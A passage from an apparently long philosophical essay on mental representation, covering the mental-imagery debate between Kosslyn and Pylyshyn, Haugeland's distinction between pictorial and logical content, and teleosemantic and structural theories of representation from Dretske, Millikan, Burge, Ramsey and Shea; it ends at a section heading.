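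The lights experiment is weak evidence against Kosslyn, whose own control group also showed no effect of distance. He can reply that distance matters only when people scan, and that they don't need to scan to imagine a light coming on. The compass task is harder to dismiss because people seem to have moved around the image without crossing the space in between. A program that stores a map in an array can do this too, since it can retrieve any cell directly. But if people can choose whether to cross that space, the array doesn't explain why crossing it takes time, so Kosslyn needs another reason why scanning, when it happens, has to be gradual.

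The tacit knowledge explanation has problems too. Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan found that people often failed to predict the results of experiments on mental scanning. Pylyshyn replied that people only needed to know what it would be like to see the things they were imagining, not any psychology. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory difficult to refute, because the main evidence that people have this knowledge may be the results it is supposed to explain. The estimate of 20 degrees could also be a problem for the theory. People can see across well over 100 degrees, so it isn't obvious why someone simulating normal vision would lose sight of the edges of an imagined horse once it spans 20. Pylyshyn could reply that people see fine detail in only a small part of that area, and that the estimate changed with the instructions.

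Pylyshyn acknowledged that tacit knowledge could not explain everything. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker asked people whether an arrow pointed at a dot they remembered. As Finke and Pinker had predicted, people took longer when the dot was farther away, but they also took unexpectedly long at the shortest distance. Pylyshyn suggested that items close together compete for attention. A result can therefore depend on the mind's fixed architecture without revealing the format of an image. Even if people's results stay the same when the instructions change, the architecture may not be responsible, because some beliefs are hard to change.

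Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis responded in 2002 that tacit knowledge was not a complete explanation of imagery, "if it is an explanation at all", and that it was unclear what theory Pylyshyn was proposing. His "null hypothesis" had been that people reason with images in the same format as they reason about anything else. But he admitted that he didn't believe this "in my heart of hearts", and claimed only that nobody had yet properly described how reasoning with images differs.

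Later scanning experiments did not settle the debate. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that the rates at which people scanned mental images were highly correlated with the rates at which they scanned things they could see. We would expect this if both tasks used the same kind of representation, but also if people remembered how quickly they normally look around and imagined doing the same.

### Looking for the picture in the brain

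Anderson had conceded that it would be unreasonable to go on doubting that the brain used pictures if scientists found a grid of data on its surface that corresponded to a picture of the object. By the 1990s, Kosslyn was looking for something like this in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. This area is laid out like the retina, with the centre of the visual field mapped towards the back of the brain and the edges farther forward.

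In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people's brains while they pictured objects with their eyes closed. The most active part of the primary visual cortex was farther forward when the imagined objects were larger, which is what we would expect if larger images extended farther from the centre of the visual field. In 1999, Kosslyn and others used magnetic pulses to disrupt this area before people compared sets of stripes. The pulses slowed people both when they could see the stripes and when they had to remember them, which suggests that the activity is more than a by-product of imagery.

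These experiments are better evidence for a spatial format than response times, because a theorist can't adjust the position of brain activity to fit a theory. But the magnetic pulses don't show whether people use the area's layout or only the area itself. A more direct test would be to remove part of the map and see whether the corresponding part of the image disappears. Martha Farah and colleagues came close to this in 1992 with a patient who was about to lose one occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex of one hemisphere. They used Kosslyn's walking task to measure the patient's largest possible image before and after the operation. The image became narrower but not shorter, as the picture theory predicts. However, the patient had also lost half of her field of view and might have been imitating what she could now see.

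Pylyshyn's main objection was that the map in the cortex has the wrong geometry. It is flat, has edges and moves with the eyes, while people can imagine a room that extends behind them. They also show the same effects when they scan or rotate imagined things in depth as they do in two dimensions. If distance on the cortex explains why scanning farther across an image takes longer, something else must explain why scanning farther in depth does too, and that explanation might cover both cases. I think this is a strong objection to treating the primary visual cortex as the display in Kosslyn's model, but people might still use the layout of the cortex for some tasks, such as comparing stripes.

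### People who report no images

*Mental Imagery*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye from the representations that cause it, which may or may not resemble pictures. Some people say they never have the experience. Francis Galton described such people in 1880, and Adam Zeman and colleagues named the condition "aphantasia" in 2015. If mental rotation required looking at a consciously experienced inner picture, people with aphantasia should find it very difficult. In 2024, Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found that people with aphantasia were slower at mental rotation than other people but more accurate, and linked this to differences in strategy.

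This makes Anderson's argument less abstract, since people may do the same task in different ways. It also shows a limit to mimicry in practice, because the two groups differed in speed and accuracy. But it doesn't show which format either group used. Someone with aphantasia might rotate a picture without being aware of it, and someone with vivid imagery might experience a picture while working out the answer in another format.

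Shuai Chang, Pearson and colleagues looked for such unexperienced images in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025). They scanned people with aphantasia who were trying to picture simple patterns. A computer program used activity in the primary visual cortex to predict, better than chance, which pattern a person was trying to picture. Information about a pattern can therefore be present in this area without any experience of seeing it, which supports Pylyshyn's warning that people's experience is a poor guide to format. However, the result is not evidence for unconscious pictures, because the program can work whenever the activity differs reliably between patterns, even if it isn't laid out like them.

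### Tracking objects without a word for "this"

Pylyshyn accused his opponents of modelling the mind on pictures that people hang on walls. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani make a similar complaint about researchers, including Pylyshyn, who model vision on language. Their example is an experiment in which people watch many shapes move around a screen and try to keep track of a few of them. Most people can follow four or five, often even when the targets change colour and shape.

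Pylyshyn inferred that vision must pick out each target with something like the word "this", which can refer to an object without describing it. Other researchers then debated whether this "visual demonstrative" is more like "this", "this F" or "this F is G", where F and G are properties such as being red. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think these questions arise only because researchers started with an analogy to language, which distracted them from a simpler explanation.

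They prefer a proposal by Vernazzani and Andrew Rubner that people track objects by their properties. At each moment, vision uses a set of properties to pick out an object. According to the proposal's Continuity Principle, people can see an object at one moment and an object a moment later as the same only if the two sets share at least one property. Suppose a red rectangle moves from left to right and turns into a green triangle. People can still follow it by its path, even though its colour and shape have changed. The principle implies that they would lose track of it if all the properties they were using changed at once.

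The proposal shows that people could track a changing object without a mental word for it, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. A target has the same colour and shape as the circles that aren't targets. The principle gives a requirement for tracking but doesn't explain how people avoid switching to the wrong circle. They presumably rely on each target's path, so the visual system must keep four or five paths separate and record which ones belong to targets. It could do this with a few memory slots, each holding the latest position of one target. These slots, which an engineer would probably call pointers, don't need a grammar.

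## The difference between recording and representing

Anderson's translation of mental pictures into sentences only has to keep different pictures distinct. Giving each picture a serial number, which doesn't describe anything, would also do that. So a translation can preserve every distinction between pictures without preserving what the pictures are about.

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in "Representational Genera" (1991) that no mechanical rule could turn a picture into a sentence with the same content, or vice versa. He later included the paper in his collection *Having Thought*. Martin Roth explains the argument in *Haugeland on Representational Genera* on the Brains Blog.

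Haugeland uses "genus" to mean a broad family of representations. Sentences and logical formulas belong to the logical genus, and pictures belong to the iconic genus. On the account he called "canonical", a sentence describing a dog can have the same content as a picture of the dog, and the two differ only in how they relate to that content. Sloman's distinction between Fregean and analogical representations fits this account because it concerns how a representation's structure relates to a thing, not what the representation shows about the thing.

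If the canonical account is right, turning a picture into words should be like turning 37 into binary 100101, which a program can do without knowing what the number stands for. Haugeland examined several supposedly easy conversions between pictures and words and rejected them.

### The photographed description

Suppose someone types "The cat is on the mat" and photographs the page. Haugeland argued that calling the photograph a translation of the sentence into pictorial form confuses representing with recording. A recording preserves features of an item so that someone can recover them later. The photograph preserves the shapes of the letters, so anyone who reads English can recover the sentence and its meaning. But the photograph's own content is a pattern of light, with dark marks on a pale background.

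We can check this by asking what would make the sentence or the photograph wrong. If the typist invented the cat, the sentence is false, but the photograph is no less accurate. If the lens adds a dark smear that isn't on the page, the photograph is inaccurate even if the sentence is true. The camera would have worked the same way on a page of nonsense or a strip of wallpaper, because nothing in the process depends on whether the marks mean anything.

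### Two kinds of content

Haugeland denied that even a photograph of the cat itself shares the sentence's content, because he was comparing "skeletal" content, which is what a representation shows before anyone fills it in with knowledge of the world. He contrasted a sentence stating that the Earth is round with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background, which seems to show the same fact. The sentence identifies a particular object and a specific property, whereas the silhouette's skeletal content is only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong. Conversely, a flat disc facing the camera would match the silhouette.

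The same test separates the typed sentence, a well-lit photograph of the cat on its mat, and a photograph of the typed page:

| Situation | Sentence | Photograph of the cat | Photograph of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is on the mat, as described | Right | Right | Right |
| A lifelike toy is there instead | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The cat is there, but in darkness | Right | Wrong | Right |
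| The page has a stain that its photograph lacks | Right | Right | Wrong |

The photograph of the toy is right in the sense that it shows the pattern of light that reached the camera. A friend who received it with the message "Here's my cat" would have reason to complain, but her complaint would depend on the message and on her knowledge of what usually looks like that.

Haugeland explained the difference by saying that sentences represent "absolute" elements and pictures represent "relative" ones. An absolute element is something that a representation can identify in isolation, such as a particular cat or the property of being round. A relative element is part of a variation. In the silhouette, the elements are levels of light at different angles of view, and what matters is how the level changes from one angle to the next. A graph of temperature over a day has the same kind of content,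 with times in place of angles, although it doesn't look like what it represents.

This difference affects what happens when someone removes detail. The philosopher John Kulvicki, writing on Aesthetics for Birds (2014), points out that people can ignore some of the detail in an image or a graph and still interpret what remains, which has correspondingly less detailed content. A blurred photograph of a cat shows a coarser pattern of light. So does a blurred photograph of the typed page, which behaves like a picture even though it shows words. The sentence on the page survives intact at first and then becomes illegible, without turning into a vaguer claim, such as that some animal is on some piece of fabric.

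If the two kinds of content differ even in their basic structure, a mechanical procedure can't convert one into the other because, in Haugeland's words, "the content is not there to convert." His example was a picture and a description of a crime scene. The description doesn't specify how light varies with the angle of view, and the picture doesn't specify which objects are present. A person can still produce one from the other by supplying the missing content. A detective can write a report from the picture because she knows that a certain pattern of light normally comes from broken glass. An artist can draw the scene from the report, but he has to choose a viewpoint, the lighting and the exact position of every fragment.

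A change of format can leave the content unchanged. The teacher's table, sentences and graph have the same content because all three name the pupils. Haugeland's argument applies when one representation names things and the other shows a pattern.

### Searching a scanned page

Suppose an office has a text file and a scan of the page with the typed sentence "The cat is on the mat". A person can read the sentence on a screen from either file. The text file consists of 21 bytes, one for each letter or space. To search it for "cat", a program looks for the ASCII codes 99, 97 and 116 in a row and finds them in the fifth, sixth and seventh bytes.

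The scan is far larger. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, and a simple file format stores one byte for each, from 0 for black to 255 for white. If the program runs the same search on these bytes, it will look for three neighbouring pixels with the shades 99, 97 and 116. It might find some at the edge of a letter or in a coffee stain, but they would have nothing to do with the word "cat".

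The search will work after a text recogniser has processed the scan. This program finds the lines of text, separates the marks, identifies which letter each one is, and writes the corresponding codes to a new file. Although the process is mechanical, it is consistent with Haugeland's claim that a "witless" conversion is impossible, because by "witless" he meant without background knowledge, not without a human being. The recogniser needs background knowledge of what letters look like, which the 8.7 million shades of grey don't supply.

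Some recognisers also use knowledge of words. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a picture of a page into a small set of numerical codes and uses a language model to write out the text. When a page contained the misspelling "ayreadl", the program wrote "already". Its precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% on pages of random letters in its most compressed mode, and from 98% to 62% in a less compressed mode. PaddleOCR-v5, which recognises characters separately from language, still achieved 89.5% on random letters.

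DeepSeek-OCR's corrections show how a knowledgeable system can supply missing information, and why this is risky. The program produced "already" where that word would normally appear, but the page had something different. The program relied more on what was likely as it kept less of the picture.

Neither recogniser has to know anything about cats to transcribe the sentence. A program that wrote "The cat is on the mat" from a photograph of a cat on a mat would need to know what cats look like, which is different from knowing what the letter *c* looks like. The search program needs neither kind of knowledge. It finds "cat" in "catalogue" and misses a page about kittens because the text file makes letters explicit but doesn't make animals explicit.

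### Is this about content or manner?

One reader of Roth's post suspected that Haugeland's conclusion depends on an ambiguity in the word "content". If it means the referent, the thing represented, a picture and a sentence can surely have the same content, since both can represent the same cat. If it means the mode of presentation, the way the referent is presented, it is much less surprising that pictures and sentences differ in content.

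Roth answered with a footnote that Haugeland added in 1997. In it, Haugeland acknowledged that his use of "content" was not standard. He meant the object itself, but "as it is represented to be", whether or not it is that way. Content in this sense is neither just a referent nor just a way of referring. A photograph of Roth's cat, Sketchy, has Sketchy as its referent, but it doesn't represent her as a cat in the way the sentence "Sketchy is a cat" does.

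The silhouette shows that this is more than a difference in manner. Ancient astronomers called Venus "Hesperus" when it appeared in the evening and "Phosphorus" when it appeared in the morning. The names present the planet differently, but no change to Venus could make "Hesperus is round" true and "Phosphorus is round" false. Making the Earth transparent, however, would make the silhouette wrong and leave the sentence true. The objection does show that Haugeland's thesis is more modest than it first sounds. He can agree that a picture and a sentence are about the same cat, as long as they differ in what they represent about it.

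### Mixtures and borderline cases

Another reader thought that representations lie on a continuum. A full-scale model, at one end, shares every feature of the original. A photograph loses the third dimension, a drawing may reduce a nose to a dot, and the map of the London Underground keeps only a few abstract relations. A sentence, at the other end, may match the world only in pairing a subject with a property. If each step removes some of the correspondence, the difference between pictures and sentences looks like one of format after all.

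Many representations are mixtures. *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* (Greenberg 2022) describes a seating chart much like the teacher's, where the names are symbols but their arrangement works like a map. In the stick figures on public signs, a circle above a thick line always means a person, while the angles of the limbs show a particular posture. Haugeland could accept both examples by saying that one sign can have two kinds of content. In the stick figure, the person would be an absolute element and the posture would be made up of relative ones.

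Greenberg also argues that the difference between icons and symbols can't lie in content. Suppose a dial with five settings, from 0 to 180 degrees, shows how much water is in a tank. Under one system, each 45 degrees stands for a gallon, so 90 degrees means 2 gallons. Under another, someone has paired the settings with the amounts at random, and 90 degrees means the tank is empty. Both systems use the same five signs and the same five contents, but Greenberg counts the first as iconic and the second as symbolic. He concludes that the difference lies in the rules that connect signs with contents. Iconic rules are systematic, like the one for the bees' dance, and symbolic rules are lists, like the one for Revere's lanterns.

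I think Haugeland's best reply is that this is a different distinction. A program with a list of five pairs could convert readings from one system to the other without any information about water, as he would expect if the contents are the same. A reading on either dial specifies that a particular tank holds a particular amount, so its content is absolute. A graph of the water level over a day would be iconic in his sense.

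Euler diagrams, which show relations between sets as overlapping circles, are a harder case. Greenberg notes that they are provably equivalent in expressive power to sentences in a restricted formal language. For example, two circles that don't overlap can mean that no cats are blue, and a program can mechanically convert them into that sentence. Haugeland would have to say that these diagrams have the same kind of content as sentences, so his division would no longer match the ordinary one between diagrams and words. That mismatch seems acceptable, because his division is meant to explain when a conversion requires knowledge. Greenberg's rules explain other things, such as why a person who has learned two settings on the first dial can work out the rest.

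A continuum among the things people design also doesn't settle whether representations in vision form one. In *Visual Icons*, Quilty-Dunn acknowledges that philosophers agree very little about what makes a representation iconic. But he identifies five properties they commonly associate with icons, including richness in items and features, and argues that these cluster in certain early visual processes. If he is right, icons in early vision may be a natural kind, even though the Underground map is hard to classify.

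### Naming a picture's content

Roth himself raised a further difficulty. We could call the pattern of light in a photograph "Pat" and then write "The scene looked like Pat." If the content of a name is just its referent, this sentence seems to express what the photograph shows, even though we could write it without knowing anything about the scene.

A sentence that names a pattern of light doesn't show how the light varies, so someone who had only the sentence couldn't tell whether the top left corner was dark. A file name such as "scan_0047" also identifies a page without preserving any of its text.

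A more serious version replaces the name with a complete description. A program could write a sentence for every pixel, starting with "The pixel in column 1, row 1 has brightness 255." This list does preserve the pattern, so another program could redraw the photograph from it. Roth suggested that Haugeland would accept that sentences can be true of the photograph's content but deny that they represent it. Adding more sentences only adds more contents of the logical kind.

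This reply is less convincing than the reply about names. If the sentences specify the light that reached the camera from each direction, whatever makes the photograph wrong will make at least one of them wrong too. Haugeland can still point to a difference in structure, because each sentence identifies one direction and one level of light and would be complete without the others. But he can't say that the conversion requires knowledge of the world. His claim about witless conversion therefore holds for descriptions of cats, mats and broken glass, but not for descriptions of the light itself. The photographed page is unaffected, because a list of its pixels doesn't mention a cat either.

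### A file that preserves everything

Some definitions of representation do not allow for Haugeland's distinction. *Logic and theory of representation* (2023) counts a set of entities as a representational system for some domain if a function can reconstitute the domain from them. The scan then represents the sentence on the page, since a recogniser can reconstitute the sentence from it, whereas for Haugeland the scan only records the sentence. Tree rings would also represent a tree's age under this definition.

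If a library scans a million pages without running text recognition, its files preserve every sentence, but none of them represents what the sentences describe. When a page gives the wrong date for a battle, an accurate scan shows the wrong date, and a scan that showed the right one would be faulty. A librarian can sort the files by brightness or find pages with wide margins, because those operations use the pattern of light. To find two pages that contradict each other, she has to read them or get a program to do so. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes statistical encodings, which can be useful by themselves, from representations whose content a system can manipulate.

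Scanning at 1,200 dots per inch would make the files sixteen times as large and show the fibres in the paper, but it would not make the files any more about the battle.

A scan can come to serve as a text. Two companies may agree to treat a scanned contract as the contract itself. The agreement changes none of the bytes in the file, but from then on the companies use the dark shapes as words, and if the scan is missing a zero, one of them may receive a tenth of the money it expected.

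## How use and the possibility of error turn stored information into representation

In a temperate climate, a tree usually adds one ring of wood a year, so a forester who counts 80 rings on a stump can infer that the tree was about 80 years old. The rings carried this information before anyone looked at them. Ramsey (2007) uses tree rings in *Demands on a representational theory* to illustrate what the philosopher Charles Peirce called an index, a sign with a causal or lawlike connection to what it stands for.

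A tree may skip a ring in a severe drought. A forester who counts 79 rings in an 80-year-old tree will then get its age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, because the tree had 79 seasons of growth and has 79 rings. A scanned contract with a missing zero is itself wrong, because two companies have agreed to act on what it shows, whereas nothing in the tree acts on the number of rings.

Many philosophers take the possibility of misrepresentation to be the mark of representation, largely because errors can explain behavior. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a man who misses his train because he thinks it is 15 minutes earlier than it is. The content of his belief explains both why he missed the train and why he reached the platform nearly 15 minutes late. Ramsey adds that if a theorist introduced a technical notion of representation that did not allow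 for error, we would conclude that the states she described had some other function.

It is hard to say what makes a state wrong. Suppose a state occurs in someone's brain when she sees a dog, but also when she sees an odd-looking fox or, in poor light, a shaggy sheep. We want to say that she has mistaken the fox for a dog, but if the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox or shaggy sheep" and is always right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Choosing the meaning that correlates most strongly with the state doesn't solve it, because that favors the longer list. As Shea points out, an object is always more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle.

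### Dretske's indicators

Fred Dretske proposed that a state can acquire the job of indicating one item on the list. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, explains the version in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which starts from a strict definition. A state v indicates a condition i if

P(i | v) = 1,

which means that i is certain to hold whenever v occurs. Indication therefore can't be wrong. If both cows and horses cause v, then v indicates only that a cow or a horse is present.

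Rupert's example involves a milking stool and a saddle. Imagine a farmhand in whom v at first has no settled effect:

1. Sometimes v occurs and he happens to fetch the stool.
2. If the animal is a cow, he gets some milk, and this success strengthens the link between v and fetching the stool.
3. If the animal is a horse, he gets nothing, and the link does not get stronger.
4. Eventually v reliably makes him fetch the stool, and it does so because of the occasions when a cow was there.

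According to Dretske, v now has the function of indicating cows, even though horses still cause it. When the farmhand carries a stool over to a horse, v has failed to perform this function, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at "full", and so has misrepresented the horse as a cow.

Dretske also wanted to show that content makes a difference to behaviour. The meaning of a brain state might be irrelevant to the movements it causes, just as the meaning of the word a soprano sings is irrelevant when her high note breaks a glass. In reply, he distinguished two kinds of cause. The triggering cause of the farmhand's walk across the barn is a physical event in his brain. The structuring cause is whatever explains why that event leads to the stool instead of the saddle, which here is that v occurred with cows.

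Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that this attempt to combine correlation with function fails. One difficulty is that, by Dretske's definition, v in the barn never indicated cows, because horses also caused it from the start. It therefore can't have come to control the farmhand's behaviour by indicating them. Learning also doesn't require certainty. If seven animals out of ten are cows, fetching the stool is useful often enough to become a habit.

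### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan looked at what happens after a signal instead of what causes it. She distinguished the producer of a representation from its consumer, the process or creature that uses it to guide what happens next. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies this distinction to vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and down when they hear a third. The first call is true if there is a leopard, because that is when climbing a tree would help the listeners survive. By the same reasoning, the second is about eagles and the third is about snakes.

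On this account, a signal can be wrong most of the time. Suppose nine leopard calls out of ten are false alarms. Climbing a tree wastes a little energy, while ignoring a leopard may be fatal, so listeners still do better by climbing every time. The call means "leopard" because the true alarms explain why listeners evolved to respond as they do. In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan made a similar point about beavers, which slap their tails on the water to warn of danger.

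A consumer can also be part of an animal's brain. Shea explains that the consumer only has to react to an internal state in a way that suits some condition it has no direct access to. It doesn't have to interpret anything, as a little reader inside the head would.

Some bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria that follow it swim away from the surface, where the oxygen would harm them. The magnets could represent either the direction of north or the direction of water with less oxygen. DeLancey's lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* emphasise that Millikan chose the second because the bacteria need to avoid oxygen and have no use for north. If someone holds a bar magnet near the bacteria and they swim to the surface, their magnets misrepresent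 where the safe water is, even though they are aligned with the field around them.

L'Hôte (2009) considers the ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of theories that derive content from evolutionary function. But these theories don't always assign a state a single content. When a fly passes a frog, a state in the frog's visual system makes the frog flick out its tongue. Egan notes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that proponents have variously claimed that this state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. If a lead pellet rolling past the frog triggers the same state, the state misrepresents the pellet on the first two readings but not on the third.

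Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's also have trouble with constant error. Perhaps nothing is coloured the way we experience it, and we are wrong about colour in the same way every time. If a state gets its content from the occasions when it worked, it must sometimes have been right. Constant error makes sense when people have set the standard in advance, as with a clock that is always five minutes fast. It is less clear that evolution could set a standard that no ancestor ever met.

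### Burge's constancies

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argued that accounts like these count too many things as representations. We can explain the bacterium's movement by describing how the field turns it and why this helped its ancestors. Adding that it represents oxygen explains nothing more. Burge would say the bacterium merely registers stimulation, meaning that its states vary with the stimulation and help it respond.

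Perception, in his view, requires perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a feature of the environment as the same while the stimulation it produces changes. Size is a simple example:

| Disc | Distance | Angle at the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm wide | 1 m | 5.7° |
| 10 cm wide | 2 m | 2.9° |
| 20 cm wide | 2 m | 5.7° |

A system that registers only the angle will treat the first and third discs alike. A system with size constancy will treat the first and second alike and the third as larger. To do this, it has to take distance into account, for example by comparing the views from two eyes. It can then be wrong about a disc even if it has registered the light correctly. For example, if it takes the third disc to be 1 metre away, it will see it as 10 centimetres wide.

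Burge also separated accuracy from biological success. A rabbit that runs from a harmless shadow may be behaving as evolution favoured, yet it has misperceived the shadow. Millikan can accept this example, because on her account a false alarm is false even if the habit of raising alarms is useful. Burge's more serious challenge concerns the bacterium, and he can use the constancies as a principled basis for excluding it. But this boundary may not be sharp. A thermostat that corrects for the heat of its own circuits also gives the same reading under different stimulation, so Burge needs to explain why this correction isn't a constancy.

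### What does a representation do?

Ramsey thinks philosophers have put too much effort into explaining where content comes from and too little into explaining what representations do. If a biologist says an organ is a pump, she has to show that it moves something. If it only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge. Similarly, a psychologist who says a brain state is a representation has to show how it functions as one. Ramsey calls this the "job description challenge".

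A theory of content alone does not meet the challenge. Someone could understand exactly how a compass needle depends on magnetic north without realising that people use compasses to find their way. It is also not enough for a process to respond to a state. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that how his digestion handles a cold beer depends on the dinner he has already eaten, but the beer does not designate the dinner.

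He objects that detectors function as "mere causal relays". In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which opens a gas valve and heats the room. The strip's position depends on the temperature and affects the heating, but so do the current in the circuit and the position of the valve. If this is enough to make the strip a representation, then the other two are representations as well, and so are many other things. We can explain the whole sequence by treating the strip as a switch that closes in the cold.

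Ramsey concludes that Dretske reduced representation to something that isn't recognisably representation. Millikan, by contrast, he criticises for leaving it unclear what it means for something inside a brain to consume a representation.

Rupert defends detectors. He points out that Ramsey repeatedly asks how information could "tell" or "inform" anyone of anything, although Dretske defined information mathematically and never claimed that it would. Rupert proposes that a detector becomes a mental representation when it belongs to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour, helps guide that behaviour partly because of what it varies with, and has come to do so through distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from errors. The thermostat's strip fails the first and third conditions.

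This implies that an identical strip could be part of a mental representation in a sufficiently intelligent robot. That isn't absurd, since what the byte 01000001 is read as also depends on the program around it. But it means Rupert has answered a slightly different question from Ramsey's, because the robot's intelligence doesn't show what the strip contributes that a switch could not.

### A map that guides a detour

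Ramsey thinks maps can meet his challenge, even inside a machine. Such a map is a structural representation, which Facchin defines as one that represents something by being structurally similar to it.

Suppose a delivery robot takes parcels from a loading dock to a store. It keeps a node in memory for each room, with pointers to the neighbouring rooms and a length for each pointer. There are three routes:

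| Route from dock to store | Lengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the corridor | 10 + 10 | 20 m |
| Through the workshop and archive | 12 + 8 + 10 | 30 m |
| Through the workshop and hall | 12 + 14 + 10 | 36 m |

The robot normally goes through the corridor. When someone locks the door between the corridor and the store, the robot deletes the pointer between them, adds up the lengths again and goes through the archive for the first time. A robot that had only learned to go to the corridor when at the dock, and to the store when in the corridor, would get stuck at the locked door.

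Suppose the programmer typed 20 instead of 10 for the distance from the archive to the store. The archive route then adds up to 40 metres, so the robot goes through the hall and travels 6 metres farther than it had to. The error makes no difference while the corridor is open, but once the door is locked, it explains why the robot takes a longer route and how much longer it is.

Rats may plan in a similar way when they pick the shortest chain of place cells. Shea notes that these chains can lead to places where a rat has only seen someone put food, as well as to places where it has eaten. The chains occur while the rat is still somewhere else, so they don't simply detect its current location.

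### Exploiting a correspondence

Shea defines a structural correspondence much as Newman defined shared structure. If V is a relation between vehicles, H is a relation between things in the world, and f assigns a thing to each vehicle, then for every pair of vehicles,

V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

For the robot, V is the relation of being joined by a pointer, and H is the relation of being joined by an open door. Such correspondences are as easy to find as Newman's. Shea's example is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London. Under some mapping, their arrangement already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India, but the British still surveyed the country. They could not use the pebbles because they would have had to know the distances in India before they could work out which relation between pebbles stood for distance.

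Shea therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. His account has three parts:

1. The system's processing must be systematically sensitive to V. The robot meets this condition because deleting any pointer affects its choice of routes in the same way.
2. H and the things it relates must matter to the system's tasks. Open doors matter to a robot that makes deliveries.
3. The correspondence must help explain how the system performs those tasks.

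Shea uses "task" to mean, roughly, an outcome that the system can bring about from different starting points or despite obstacles. The outcome must also have been established by natural selection, learning, the system's own survival or deliberate design.

The alarm calls fail these conditions for the same reason as the bees' dances do. Shea notes that we could order the three calls by how high off the ground the predators usually are, but the monkeys never compare one call with another. Each call still represents a predator, because the monkeys exploit the correlation between calls and predators.

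The relation V must also exist independently of how the system reacts to it. Suppose a second robot has a list of instructions, one for each room, but no pointers. We could call two rooms "related" if their instructions send the robot in the same direction. This relation might correspond to something in the building, but it exists only because of what the robot does, so it can't help the robot decide what to do. Shea makes this objection to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who allowed correspondences that depend entirely on an interpretive code.

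How a system uses a map also helps to determine what the map is about. A delivery robot's map might fit a building in another city equally well, just as a grid of temperatures can match a grid of heights. But the robot uses the map to get around the building it works in, and the other building plays no part in explaining how it delivers the parcels.

Simple machines make the third condition harder to apply. Cummins described a toy car that carries a card with a slot cut in it. As the car moves, its wheels pull the card past a pin in the slot, and the pin's position steers the car. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a track, the car gets through without touching the sides. Shea accepts that the car exploits the correspondence, provided that its task is to reach the end of the track and it can start from various points. Egan is less convinced, because the car can't handle any other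 track. She also cites François Tonneau's complaint that if the card represents the track, a key represents a lock.

Unlike the key, the card works only if the car keeps its place on it. The car does this by moving the pin along the slot as it moves along the track. If the wheels slip, the pin will be in the wrong place and the car will turn too early or too late. But this difference is slight, and someone who refuses to call the card a representation can still accept that the robot has a representation.

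### Do maps and detectors differ in kind?

Structural representation appeals to philosophers partly because it seems to exclude detectors from counting as representations. Critics typically object that theories of representation are too liberal, counting too many things as representations. Defenders cite structural representations to answer this objection while preserving some of cognitive science's explanations (Artiga 2026).

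Morgan argues that the distinction between detectors and structural representations disappears once both notions are properly spelled out. For example, a liquid thermometer seems to be a detector, but the relation "higher than" between column heights corresponds to the relation "hotter than" between temperatures, as in a structural representation. Morgan also argues that plants have structural representations. Many plants have an internal clock that keeps in step with day and night, so they can prepare for dawn before it gets light. If this clock counts as a structural representation, having one is not enough to have a mind.

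Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, thinks that structural representations are just analog ones. On this view, a thermometer is an analog representation that varies in one dimension, while a map or a photograph varies in several. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, prefers to distinguish the two, because an analog format becomes structural only when a system uses the relations between its vehicles to compute something about the relations between the things they represent.

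Mallory's condition is close to Shea's, and it clearly separates two uses of a thermometer in Morgan's example. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 18 degrees uses only the current reading. If an engineer adds a memory and a procedure that compares today's reading with yesterday's, the thermostat uses the relation between the two readings to detect whether the room is getting colder. The two uses therefore differ in kind, although the thermometer is unchanged and the modification is small.

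*Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (Butlin, 2022) also challenges the emphasis on structure. Cognitive scientists often say that the mind builds models of its environment, and most philosophers who discuss this take a model to be a structural representation. Butlin draws on work in artificial intelligence to argue that something is a model because of its content.

Researchers who train programs by reward distinguish "model-free" programs from "model-based" ones. A model-free program might record that going from the dock to the corridor has usually turned out well. A model-based program records where the action leads, such as "from the dock, this door leads to the corridor". Both can use the same data structure, a table with a row for each action. When someone locks the door to the store, the model-based program can change one row and work out a new route, while the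 model-free one has to learn from experience which actions still turn out well.

The robot could also replace its pointers with a list of sentences about doors and lengths. It would take the same detour, perhaps more slowly, but it is doubtful whether a list of sentences has the structure of the building. The example supports Butlin's view of what models are. It is less of a problem for Shea, who wants to know what gives a map its content. A program can be model-based only if its table is about actions and their results, and exploited correspondence is one explanation of how a table could be about them.

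### Content as a gloss

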